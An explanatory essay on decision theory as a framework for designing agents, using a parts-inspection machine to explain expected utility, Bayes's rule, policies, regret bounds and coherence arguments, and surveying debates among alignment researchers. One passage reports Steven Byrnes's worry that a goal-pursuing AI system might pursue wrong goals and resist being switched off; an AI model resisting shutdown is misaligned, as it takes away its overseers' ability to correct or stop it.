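# Decision theory as a framework for designing agents

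## The parts of a decision problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it has goals but does not know what its choices will lead to. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists all contribute to it. Under its central doctrine, expected utility theory, the best act is the one whose possible results are best on average, weighted by their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates two uses of this doctrine. Classical economists often use it descriptively, to explain how people do decide, but it makes faulty predictions in many real situations. Those failures do not settle whether it is right when used normatively, as an account of how people should decide. A designer's interest is mostly normative, because the designer has some control over how a machine will choose and needs a standard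 for judging ways of choosing.

### A machine that inspects parts

A small example contains every element of a decision problem. A machine handles parts one at a time from a production line. Ten percent of the parts are defective, and they look just like good ones. The machine can ship a part or scrap it. Shipping a good part is worth 10, shipping a defective one is worth −100, and scrapping any part is worth 0. The machine can also test a part before deciding, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. The test passes 90% of good parts and fails 90% of defective ones.

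Decision theorists describe such a situation in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things the agent can do, here shipping or scrapping the part. States are the possible conditions of the world that affect the result but are outside the agent's control, here the part being good or defective. An outcome is what results from one act in one state. Together these make up a decision problem, and without the test, this one fits in a small table.

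| Act | Part is good (probability 0.9) | Part is defective (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 10 | −100 |
| Scrap | 0 | 0 |

The table rests on the assumptions that exactly one state holds, that the agent performs exactly one act, and that every act is possible in every state. It also rests on the assumption that the choice has no bearing on the state. For example, shipping a part does not make it more or less likely to be defective. This last assumption is harmless on a production line, but it fails in some problems, and decision theorists disagree about what to do in them.

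How much to put into a state is a matter of judgement. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), one of the theory's founding texts, defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The "world" is only whatever the person is concerned with, which may be a single egg that might be rotten. For the machine, it is one part on the belt. Savage says that a larger world does no harm in principle, but that the largest one, the entire history of the universe, is too vague to be useful, and that "modest little worlds" often make the work simpler.

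### Averaging over the states

The numbers in the table are utilities. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes, and better gambles over outcomes, get higher values. Utilities need not be sums of money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do the same. Both face the same odds and the same prize, so the ducats must be worth different amounts to them. Most decision theorists today interpret utility as a measure of what the agent prefers.

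The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as the ranking of the outcomes. If shipping a defective part had a utility of −50 instead of −100, the ranking would stay the same, but shipping every part untested would now be better than scrapping every part. The choice of unit and zero point makes no difference. If the designer doubles every utility and adds 7, every comparison between acts comes out as it did before.

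The other ingredient is probability. Some theorists take probabilities to be degrees of belief and others take them to be objective chances. The 10% might be a count from last year's records or an engineer's estimate for a line that has not yet started up, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does A. For the machine without its test this gives

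EU(ship) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

EU(scrap) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0

So a machine with no test should scrap every part, even though nine in ten are good. Shipping and scrapping are equally good when the probability of a defect is 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. Scrapping is better above that probability, and this production line's defect rate of 10% is slightly above it.

### What a test result changes

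A test result is evidence, and Bayes's rule gives the probability that a hypothesis h should have once evidence e has come in:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(h | e) is the posterior, its probability afterward. P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the probability of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true.

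Of 1,000 parts, 900 are good and 100 are defective. The test passes 810 of the good parts and fails 90. It passes 10 of the defective parts and fails 90. Of the 180 parts that fail, 90 are defective, so a part that fails has a 50% chance of being defective. Of the 820 that pass, 10 are defective, so a part that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being defective.

Good parts are nine times as common as defective ones, so a test that is right nine times in ten raises as many false alarms as true ones. The resulting 50% surprises many people, who expect a figure near 90%.

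The machine now uses each posterior in place of the prior in the expected utility formula. After a fail, shipping is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so the machine should scrap the part. After a pass, shipping is worth about 8.7, so the machine should ship it. (The cost of the test is already spent in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice.) The test is useful because its two results put the probability of a defect on opposite sides of the 9.1% line. If both results left that probability above the line, the machine would scrap the part either way, and the test would cost 1 without changing the decision.

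An agent must therefore also decide whether to gather information before acting. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), treat this decision as a separate task for programs that diagnose diseases or faulty machines. It comes between diagnosing the problem and choosing a treatment, and the program has to weigh a possibly more accurate diagnosis against the cost of the extra test.

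### Acts and policies

Once the machine can test a part, the sensible act depends on the result, so the designer has to compare policies rather than single acts. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every history of observations the agent might have. For example, "test the part, ship it if it passes, and otherwise scrap it" is a policy that combines the acts of testing, shipping and scrapping.

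Two of the six policies skip the test, and the other four use it but differ in their responses to a pass and a fail. In a table of these policies, each state must specify both whether the part is good and what result the test would give, because a good part may pass or fail and the outcome of some policies depends on which. The utilities below include the cost of the test.

| Policy | Good, would pass (0.81) | Good, would fail (0.09) | Defective, would pass (0.01) | Defective, would fail (0.09) | Expected utility |
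|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship untested | 10 | 10 | −100 | −100 | −1 |
| Scrap untested | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, ship if it passes, otherwise scrap | 9 | −1 | −101 | −1 | 6.1 |
| Test, ship either way | 9 | 9 | −101 | −101 | −2 |
| Test, scrap either way | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Test, scrap if it passes, otherwise ship | −1 | 9 | −1 | −101 | −9.1 |

The best policy is worth 6.1 per part. Calculating from the posteriors gives the same figure, since 82% of parts pass, shipping a part that passed is worth about 8.66, and 0.82 × 8.66 minus the cost of 1 is 6.1. In this problem, choosing a whole policy in advance leads to the same behaviour as choosing the best act after each result.

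That policy still makes mistakes. Out of 1,000 parts, it ships 10 defective ones and scraps 90 good ones, whereas a machine with perfect information about each part's condition would make no errors and earn 9 per part. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, distinguishes rationality from perfect knowledge with the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is crushed by a door that fell off an airliner. Crossing was still rational, because rationality concerns the best expected result given what the agent has perceived so far. No designer could build an agent that always achieved the best actual result. The same chapter holds that crossing a busy road without looking is irrational, even for someone who has perceived no truck, because looking first was possible and had a higher expected value. The inspecting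 machine's test, like looking, gathers information before a decision.

Russell and Norvig call a policy the "agent function" and distinguish it from the "agent program", which runs on the hardware. The function describes only the agent's outward behavior, so different programs can implement the same function. A machine that multiplies out the whole table for every part has the best policy, and so does a machine that tests every part and has a wire from the "fail" lamp to the scrap chute.

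### Where the theory came from

Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of winnings, whereas earlier writers averaged the winnings. Nineteenth-century economists were not persuaded. According to *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (Zappia, 2026), William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall agreed that each extra coin is worth less than the last, but objected that nobody could separate the utility of a prize from the pleasure or displeasure of gambling for it.

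The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way around this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", published in 1931, after his death. He showed how to recover both a person's degrees of belief and their utilities from the bets they would accept. Economists took almost no notice for twenty years. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who did not cite Ramsey, gave a set of axioms for preferences over gambles with known probabilities. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. In 1954 Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities are not given and the agent has to use its own. He had first followed the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, and came to Ramsey later. He wrote to de Finetti in 1961, in a letter quoted by Zappia, that Ramsey "anteceded me in the whole matter".

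A precursor of the parts machine also dates from this period. In Savage's best-known example, which Jeffrey quotes in *Savage's Omelet* (online 2022), someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg, possibly rotten, lies beside it. One of the three available acts is to break the sixth egg into a saucer and inspect it.

Von Neumann was a founder of both decision theory and artificial intelligence, as Henrion and colleagues note. In the 1960s, some of the first diagnostic programs applied Bayes's rule directly. Many AI researchers then lost interest, partly because they thought decision theory required an impractical amount of computation and could not adequately express what human experts know. Interest returned in the 1980s along with belief nets, diagrams that show which uncertain quantities affect which others and so reduce the number of probabilities a program needs. *Introduction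 to This Special Issue* (Haddawy, 1999) reported a surge of work on decision-theoretic methods over the previous five years.

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) already tied rationality to expected success given what the agent has perceived. In *Intelligent Agents*, from a later edition, a rational agent is one that, for each possible sequence of perceptions, selects an action it can expect to maximize its performance measure, given those perceptions and any knowledge the designer built in. This is expected utility theory in engineering terms. The performance measure serves as the utility function, the built-in knowledge serves as the prior, and the definition as a whole describes a policy.

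Expected utility theory has serious rivals. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) calls it the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists four standing challenges to it: infinite values, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

### What the example hides

The parts machine is easy because someone has already largely simplified its environment and choices. *Intelligent Agents* mentions a very similar robot, which accepts or rejects parts on a conveyor belt, as an example of a real environment that is simple because the lighting never changes, nothing unfamiliar comes down the belt, and the robot has only two possible actions.

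The −100 reflects someone's judgment that one defective part in a customer's hands cancels out ten good ones, and the machine cannot check that judgment. In principle, a designer can work out such a figure from the gambles the owner would accept. The figure does not always have to be exact. With everything else held fixed, "test, ship if it passes, otherwise scrap" remains the best policy for any loss between about 21 and 710. If the loss is smaller, the test isn't worth its cost, and if it is larger, the machine should scrap everything.

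The 10% defect rate also doesn't need to be exact. The same policy is best for any rate from about 2.2% to 42%, so a designer who is sure only that the rate is in that range can still choose the policy. A designer with a new supplier and no records may not know even that much, and must then either choose a prior with little evidence or look for a decision rule that doesn't need one.

Parts also arrive in sequence. Five failures in a row suggest that something upstream has broken, and then 10% is the wrong prior for the sixth part. When the past affects what to expect next, a policy has to cover whole histories, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a world with 100 possible states at each moment, where there are 100 billion billion possible histories of just ten moments.

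Comparing six policies takes almost no time, but comparing billions does, and the belt keeps moving in the meantime. Calculating expected utilities is therefore another action the machine could take, and the time it takes counts against it. *Bounded Rationality* observes that if the choice is between turning left, turning right, and stopping to calculate which is better, turning either way will generally have a higher expected utility than stopping.

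## What part the theory plays in a design

A designer who knows that the best inspection policy earns 6.1 per part still has to decide how to use that knowledge. Decision theory can serve as a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a decision right, whatever process produced it. It can also be the decision procedure, the process or algorithm that the agent follows. Or it can be a performance standard, an ideal that no machine runs but that the designer uses to judge a real algorithm's results.

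### Three machines on the same belt

Suppose the factory tries out a calculating machine, a lookup machine and an apprentice machine. The calculating machine stores the defect rate, the accuracy of the test and the utilities, and uses them to work out whether to test each part and what to do next. The lookup machine calculates nothing. It tests every part and stores only two rules, which are to ship a part that passes and scrap a part that fails. Both machines follow the best policy, so both satisfy the criterion of maximizing expected utility, but only the calculating machine uses that criterion as a procedure for choosing what to do.

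The theorems behind expected utility give a designer no reason to prefer an agent that calculates expected utilities. Lucius Bushnaq points out in an online comment that none of them requires an agent's preferences to appear explicitly in its algorithm. He thinks anyone who wants mathematics about the internal structure of agents should look to another field.

The two machines behave differently once conditions change. If the defect rate falls to 1%, shipping parts untested earns 8.9 per part, while the old policy earns about 7.8, because it pays for every test and scraps a tenth of the good parts in order to catch very few bad ones. Given the new rate, the calculating machine stops testing. The lookup machine goes on testing and loses about 1.1 per part until somebody rewrites its two lines. (The calculating machine does no better if nobody corrects the rate it has stored.)

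The apprentice machine learned by copying a human inspector, and nobody knows exactly what rule it learned. Like the inspector, it scraps one part in ten at random without testing it, and otherwise follows the best policy. It therefore earns 5.49 per part on average, 0.61 less than the best policy. The designer can measure that shortfall without knowing how the machine works inside, and in doing so uses expected utility as a performance standard.

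### Assessing a choice and guiding one

According to Buchak's (2009) review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single version of decision theory can guide an agent's deliberation, assess its choices, and also explain and predict them. Part of his argument concerns utility. If utility only measures what the agent already chooses, an assessor has no grounds for faulting a choice in a new situation. If utility measures how good outcomes really are, the assessor has those grounds, but the agent cannot use the measure because it has only its own beliefs about what is good. Bermúdez also argues that the roles depend on one another, so that a theory that cannot guide choices cannot assess them either. He concludes that decision theory cannot play any of these roles.

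Buchak is mostly convinced of the incompatibility, but not of the further conclusion. Assessors look at things the agent cannot deliberate about, such as whether it set up the decision problem properly, so it seems to her that a theory can be good for assessment and useless for guidance. Her point applies to the inspection line, where an engineer may notice that the table leaves out a useful act, such as sending doubtful parts to a human inspector, while the calculating machine compares only the acts in its table. A person deliberating alone has to be both assessor and agent, but a designer and a machine can divide these roles and have different information.

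*The End of Decision Theory* argues that decision theorists describe how an idealised decider decides in order to help explain real behaviour, not to guide it. On this view, people should not try to imitate the ideal decider, because much of what it does makes sense only given how it differs from them. The same caution applies to a machine that works beside a moving belt and has limited time to calculate.

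### Choosing what to install

The designer can also apply the criterion to the choice of which procedure to install. If each calculation costs 0.01 in electricity and delay, the calculating machine earns 6.09 per part and the lookup machine earns 6.1. On a line that never changes, a designer who wants to maximize expected utility should therefore install the lookup machine, even though it doesn't calculate expected utility.

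Ben Garfinkel made a similar point about causal decision theory in an online exchange with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the theory of ideal agents. Garfinkel distinguishes a criterion, R_CDT, from a procedure, P_CDT. An act is rational under R_CDT only if the agent can expect it to cause the greatest increase in value. P_CDT is the procedure of always taking the acts that satisfy R_CDT. Someone can believe R_CDT and still refuse to build an agent that runs P_CDT, because R_CDT also applies to the act of building the agent.

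The decision theory an agent runs matters when something can predict the agent. Suppose a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it foresees that the agent will leave behind a smaller, visible prize. By the time the agent chooses, the box is already full or empty, so taking both prizes causes the better result, and an agent running P_CDT takes both. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty. A designer who acts before the prediction and cares only about effects therefore does better to build an agent that leaves the smaller prize.

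Garfinkel is sympathetic to causal decision theory, but he does not think people should build AI systems that consistently act on it. He knew of a few others who held both views, though he admitted the sample was small. Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing when it sometimes recommends following a different procedure. Many people think utilitarianism is self-effacing, because calculating the welfare effects of every act takes a lot of effort and because others react badly to people who do it. Garfinkel notes that few take this as proof that utilitarianism is false.

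Bensinger replied from a tradition that the philosopher Greene called "success-first" decision theory in 2018, which ties the rationality of a way of choosing to how well its users do. David Gauthier held in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. Christopher Meacham proposed a milder principle in 2010, that there is a prima facie reason to prefer one theory to another if its users can generally expect to end up richer.

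By this measure, causal decision theory has a serious fault, because an agent following it would want to rewrite itself to follow a different rule. Bensinger thinks the new rule would also be odd. An agent that rewrote itself at twenty would take account of similarities between its decisions and other agents' that arose after its twentieth birthday, but ignore those that came from a shared childhood. Garfinkel doubted this detail, because he did not think the rewritten agent would take account of any such similarities.

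His main objection was that success-first criteria can require an agent to do something it knows will make matters worse in its present situation, because a policy of doing so has better results on average. He finds this harder to accept than self-effacement, though he says he is relying on intuition. Bensinger answered that the policy loses only in extremely improbable situations and gains more in all the others.

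Much of this disagreement makes no difference to what a designer should build. Bensinger and Garfinkel would both build the agent that leaves the smaller prize. Bensinger doesn't insist on particular steps inside it, since functional decision theory, which MIRI developed, concerns what an agent decides and not how it computes the decision. Garfinkel first said that rival criteria mostly agree about the design of AI systems, but he became less sure because they may disagree about cooperation between agents that have no causal contact. Outside such cases, a designer can choose between procedures by comparing the results of installing them, without first settling which criterion is correct.

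### A limit that no machine has to reach

In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI compares a performance standard to the limit on heat engines in thermodynamics. No engine that runs between a heat source at 500 kelvin and a heat sink at 300 kelvin can convert more than 40% of the heat it absorbs into work. Only an ideal engine, called a Carnot engine, would reach that limit. Nobody can build one, but the limit applies to every real engine, and each departure from the ideal, such as heat leaking from the combustion chamber, is a possible place to improve. Similarly, no other method of updating on evidence has a better expected score than Bayes's rule, and this holds even for reasoners who cannot carry out the calculation.

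Yudkowsky's other example is a maze. Every solvable maze has a shortest path, but a walker at a junction cannot simply choose to follow it. A walker with a poor memory might keep one hand on the left wall, which works in any maze where connected walls join the start to the exit. The route may be long, and comparing it with the shortest path shows how much distance a better method could save. But a walker who leaves the wall even once to take an apparent shortcut could end up circling a detached island of walls forever. Adding one ideal step to a non-ideal procedure can make the whole procedure worse.

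On the inspection line the ideal earns 6.1 per part, and the engineer can trace the apprentice machine's shortfall to the parts it never tests. That figure takes the defect rate as known, however. A machine that has to discover the rate needs a standard that allows for the cost of learning, and theorists of machine learning use regret for this purpose. Regret is the shortfall between what an agent obtained and what a stated comparison policy would have obtained. One version, Bayesian regret, averages the expected shortfall over a prior:

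BR(n) = Σ P(h) × [V*(h, n) − V(h, n)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h, and P(h) is the prior probability of each. V*(h, n) is the expected total utility, over n parts, of the best policy for someone who knows from the start that h is true. V(h, n) is the algorithm's expected total if h is true. Regret vanishes in the limit if BR(n)/n approaches zero as n grows.

Suppose the defect rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The lookup machine loses 1.09 per part if the rate is 1% and nothing if it is 10%, so its regret averages about 0.55 per part however long it runs. A machine that counts failures can do better. The test fails 10.8% of parts at the lower defect rate and 18% at the higher one, so 500 tests will nearly always distinguish them. If the rate is 1%, the machine loses about 545 during those tests compared with shipping everything, and then stops testing. The average loss over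 the two possibilities is about 270, which is 0.03 per part over 10,000 parts and 0.0003 over a million. (On longer runs the machine should test for slightly longer, to keep the small chance of a mistake from mattering.) This machine does not need Bayes's rule either, because it can use a fixed rule such as stopping if fewer than 72 of the first 500 parts fail.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposes a general standard of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards. She claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that goes to zero in the limit relative to some natural prior. She believes this is true even of deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for those systems or how fast their regret shrinks.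 This standard uses the Bayesian agent to measure an algorithm's success and doesn't restrict how the algorithm works.

The word "natural" matters because almost any algorithm would pass if its designer could choose the prior afterwards. The lookup machine, for example, has zero regret against a prior that is certain of the 10% rate. A guarantee that regret vanishes in the limit is also weak, since a machine that ships its first million parts untested and performs perfectly from then on would satisfy it. So the designer also has to specify the terms of the comparison. In *Desiderata for decision theory*, Benson-Tilsen lists several that can vary, including the agent's memory and computing time, the rival policies, the kinds of environment, and whether the results have to hold in practice or only in the limit.

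Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that highly capable systems will be even roughly Bayesian, in the sense of keeping a list of hypotheses and adjusting the probability of each as evidence comes in. He argues that to invent new concepts at a human level, a system must steer its own thinking, with rewards making some thoughts more likely, as in the human brain. But a system that pursues goals as it thinks could come to pursue the wrong ones, and might resist being switched off because that would interrupt its work.

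Kosoy's standard concerns only performance, so it does not exclude such systems. Byrnes replies that nobody will prove a regret bound for one without first dealing directly with the question of what it is trying to do, and that there may be no provable bound. He marked his confidence in the analysis as low. If he is right, the main safety problems would have to be solved before a regret bound could be proved, so seeking a bound would not avoid them.

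### Leaving the theory open

A designer might also avoid choosing a decision theory and let the AI system work it out. Paul Christiano suggests this in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He starts from a utility function U(w), defined as how good he would judge a world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. An agent would ordinarily use it by choosing the act a with the highest value of

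E[U(w) | do(a)]

which is the expected utility of the world given that the agent does a. To make this exact, the designer has to say what "given that the agent does a" means, which is the point on which causal decision theory and its rivals disagree, and has to supply probabilities for the possible worlds. Christiano instead defines U′(a) as how good he would judge the act a to be after the same reflection, and has the agent maximize the expected value of U′(a).

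On the inspection line, such a machine would estimate how the owner, after ideal reflection, would rate "ship this part, which has just failed its test". The owner would also settle questions about decision theory during that reflection, and until the machine had the answers, it would treat them as another uncertainty. This approach spares the designer from committing early to a definition that may be mistaken. Christiano does not claim that it saves any computation, because a successful system must still reason about the consequences of its actions.

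One difficulty is that the imagined judge has to understand the consequences of every possible act. Christiano thinks the judge only has to be as wise as the AI system, since a consequence the system cannot anticipate will not affect its choice. He adds that acts may be easier to judge than whole worlds.

Christiano's own reservation is about how advanced systems will work internally. They probably won't calculate the value of every act and pick the best, because they will also have to think about how to think. Maximizing the expected value of U(w) may turn out to be a useful principle for organising all the parts of such a system, in which case it is unclear whether U′(a) would be a satisfactory replacement for U(w). Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, but he thinks the case is weaker than people often assume and is not convinced that humans need to do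 the work instead of leaving it to an AI.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, an alternative to causal decision theory, takes a related view in *On the Purposes of Decision Theory Research*. He is not optimistic that people will settle decision theory definitively, so he wants any potentially superintelligent system to be able to find and fix flaws in how it makes decisions. He compares this to factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is much easier than factoring the number oneself.

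One reader objected by asking how anyone could trust a system to repair flaws that its designers could not check for. Another thought the proposal was circular, since people need a safe AI to answer the question and need the answer to build a safe AI. Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw to check against, and that any such definition might itself be flawed. He also guessed that a system with a roughly sound approach to philosophy would be more likely to correct its own errors than one with a roughly sound decision theory. His proposal depends heavily on that guess, which he supports with a brief comparison to how people reason. Christiano's version has a similar weakness, since it depends on how the designer describes the ideal reflection and how well the system predicts its outcome.

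### The case for and against studying ideal agents

Bensinger says that MIRI worked on decision theory because its researchers thought that puzzles about choice showed gaps in the general understanding of good reasoning, and that developers with those gaps would be "flying blind". He says the aim was not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Evolution produced human beings without understanding probability theory, and trial and error might likewise produce an artificial reasoner, but its developers could not tell in advance which designs were promising or trace a fault to its cause. Bensinger's colleague Nate Soares compared the theory to the law of gravity. Working out that law looks nothing like building a rocket, but engineers who know it can build one much more easily.

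Rice and Manheim (2022) identify four versions of this argument, some stronger than others, in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*. The most modest is that research on ideal agents produces some useful knowledge about safety, not that this research should come before other work. The "deconfusion" argument, which Bensinger and Soares both make, is that nobody can hope to make advanced AI safe while so confused about what agents are. The other two arguments call for a precise theory. In one, engineers would use the theory to build at least one well-understood agent from the ground up. In the other, they would use it to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one whose workings nobody understands.

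Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a precise theory is coming. A commenter, gsastry, asked him whether an idealised reasoner might be to AI what the Carnot engine is to real engines. Shah was unsure that such a reasoner exists, and referred to "Realism about rationality", Richard Ngo's term for the view, which Ngo doubts, that good reasoning has a simple and precise theory behind it. Even if the ideal does exist, Shah thought researchers were unlikely to discover it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before somebody built powerful AI by other means, especially if powerful AI was coming soon.

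Shah accepted that more advanced agents should be harder to exploit with a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves an agent where it began but poorer. He also accepted that some utility function will probably describe their behaviour. He denied that the function has to be simple or that the agent has to calculate with it. For example, an observer can describe the lookup machine as maximizing expected utility, but that description gives no information about the machine's two stored lines.

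Rice and Manheim report that by 2020 Shah was arguing that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support further layers of theory or engineering. They also cite Christiano's suspicion that the details of good reasoning are "messy", and the objection of Daniel Dewey, of the funder Open Philanthropy, that existing mathematical models of an ideal learner did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems and that future ones might need too much computation. In 2017 Dewey gave this kind of research around a 10% chance of being very helpful, partly because he thought training systems to reason as people do was more promising.

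These criticisms are strongest against the hope of building or predicting advanced agents from a precise theory. They are weaker against using expected utility as a standard in a well-defined problem, where the designer can calculate the ideal result. The history of the field is also some evidence against the critics. When Shah said that MIRI's newer theories did little to help people understand the game-playing program AlphaGo, another participant agreed, but pointed out that probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory had contributed a great deal to building its successor, AlphaZero. Whether the newer work could be as successful remained an open question. Shah said he would be surprised if it influenced the first powerful systems, if those arrived soon.

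He did find it plausible that people would need this kind of understanding to make AI systems safe once they are far more capable than humans, and he expected earlier AI systems to help people reach it. Benson-Tilsen also thinks it plausible that AI can be safe and useful without a deeper theory of decision-making. He still favours starting on the theory now, because the problems may take a long time to solve and each step may depend on the one before it.

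## Stating what the agent should try to do

Somebody has to supply the utilities, whichever role decision theory plays in a design. The owner of the inspection line may be sure that shipping a defective part is bad but not know why it should count as −100 rather than −50. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which such numbers exist, and it suggests questions the designer can ask to find them.

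### From preferences to numbers

The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, so shipping an untested part counts as a lottery. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley states it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
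- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance p of X and otherwise Z to the same chance of Y and otherwise Z. This holds for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

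The owner ranks shipping a good part above scrapping a part, and scrapping above shipping a defective part. Because the unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, the designer can set scrapping at 0 and shipping a good part at 10. The third number, x, has to come from the owner. The designer asks how likely a defect would have to be before the owner was equally happy to ship the part or scrap it. If the owner answers 1 in 11, then

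(10/11) × 10 + (1/11) × x = 0

and x is −100. An answer of 1 in 6 would have made it −50.

Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that the question has an answer. Independence lets the designer reuse that answer in other gambles, such as shipping a part that has passed the test. The designer can also check the owner's answers for consistency. Scrapping a part after testing it and shipping an untested part at the line's 10% defect rate both have a utility of −1, so the owner should be indifferent between them. An owner who strongly prefers one has either misjudged an answer or violated an axiom.

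### Paying to go in a circle

The usual argument against violating an axiom is the money pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) introduces with an example from the 1950s. A dean has offered an applicant a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The applicant prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, which is less prestigious and pays only slightly more, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the applicant also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays much more. The applicant pays the dean a $20 bribe to exchange the full professorship for the assistant post, another $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. The applicant now has the original offer and $60 less.

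This scheme fails against anyone who foresees it. An applicant who knows that the associate post will lead to a paid return to the full professorship can stop at the assistant post, which they prefer to the full professorship minus a bribe. Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence. The dean first offers to let the applicant pay $20 to keep the full professorship and leave. If the applicant refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, he will offer a free choice between the assistant post and the full professorship.

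The applicant reasons backwards from the last step, where they would choose the assistant post. Knowing this, they would accept the associate post at the second step, because they prefer it to the assistant post. So at the first step they are really choosing between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. They prefer the latter, so their foresight leads them to pay $20 for the full professorship, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

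### The coherence argument and its critics

Writers on AI safety also use money pumps to argue about what advanced machines will be like, as Yudkowsky does in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more people with the same money. When no change in his spending would save more lives, his choices fit a single price per life (apart from complications with very large purchases), even if he never thinks of one.

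Another example concerns independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles amounts to tossing a coin for the right to play the first pair, so independence requires the same choice in both. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects the gamble. Before the coin toss, someone with the common preferences pays a penny to move it from the $1 million to the chance of $5 million. If the toss goes their way, they pay another penny to move it back. (A person who foresaw the second payment would not make the first, so this example has the same weakness as the dean's first scheme.)

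Yudkowsky concludes that an agent's behaviour will fit some probabilities and utilities unless the agent is giving up things it wants for nothing. He expects this by default of sufficiently advanced machines, at least approximately and as far as humans can see. He says his demonstrations are intuitive arguments and the real theorems have much harder proofs.

Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. The creature maximizes a function that assigns 1 to its exact history of twitches and 0 to every other history. Similarly, the applicant who loses $60 to the dean maximizes a function that ranks being fleeced above all other histories. So a proof that an agent maximizes some utility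 function does not show that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts replies that coherence depends on the preferences the agent actually has. A creature that wants food but twitches instead is failing by its own standard, even if an observer could invent a utility function that the twitching maximizes. This is a good answer, but it relies on a premise about what the agent wants, which the theorem does not supply.

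A designer can decide what counts as an outcome. For example, if the owner of a machine that tests parts assigns utilities to the parts shipped, the parts scrapped and the cost of tests, then the machine wastes money when it pays for a series of swaps that leaves it with the part it started with.

### Options an agent cannot rank

Thornley raises a different objection, that none of the theorems people cite proves that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy. (One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results, about bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

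Completeness is the axiom he doubts most. An agent with no strict preference between two things may be indifferent, or may have what philosophers call a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when the egg comes with a dollar. An owner might find it similarly hard to compare injuries to workers with late deliveries.

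Such a gap seems to expose the agent to a money pump. An agent with the egg may swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, without ever choosing something it likes less than the alternative. Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything strictly worse than an option the agent has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent can keep the album but cannot take the egg minus a dollar.

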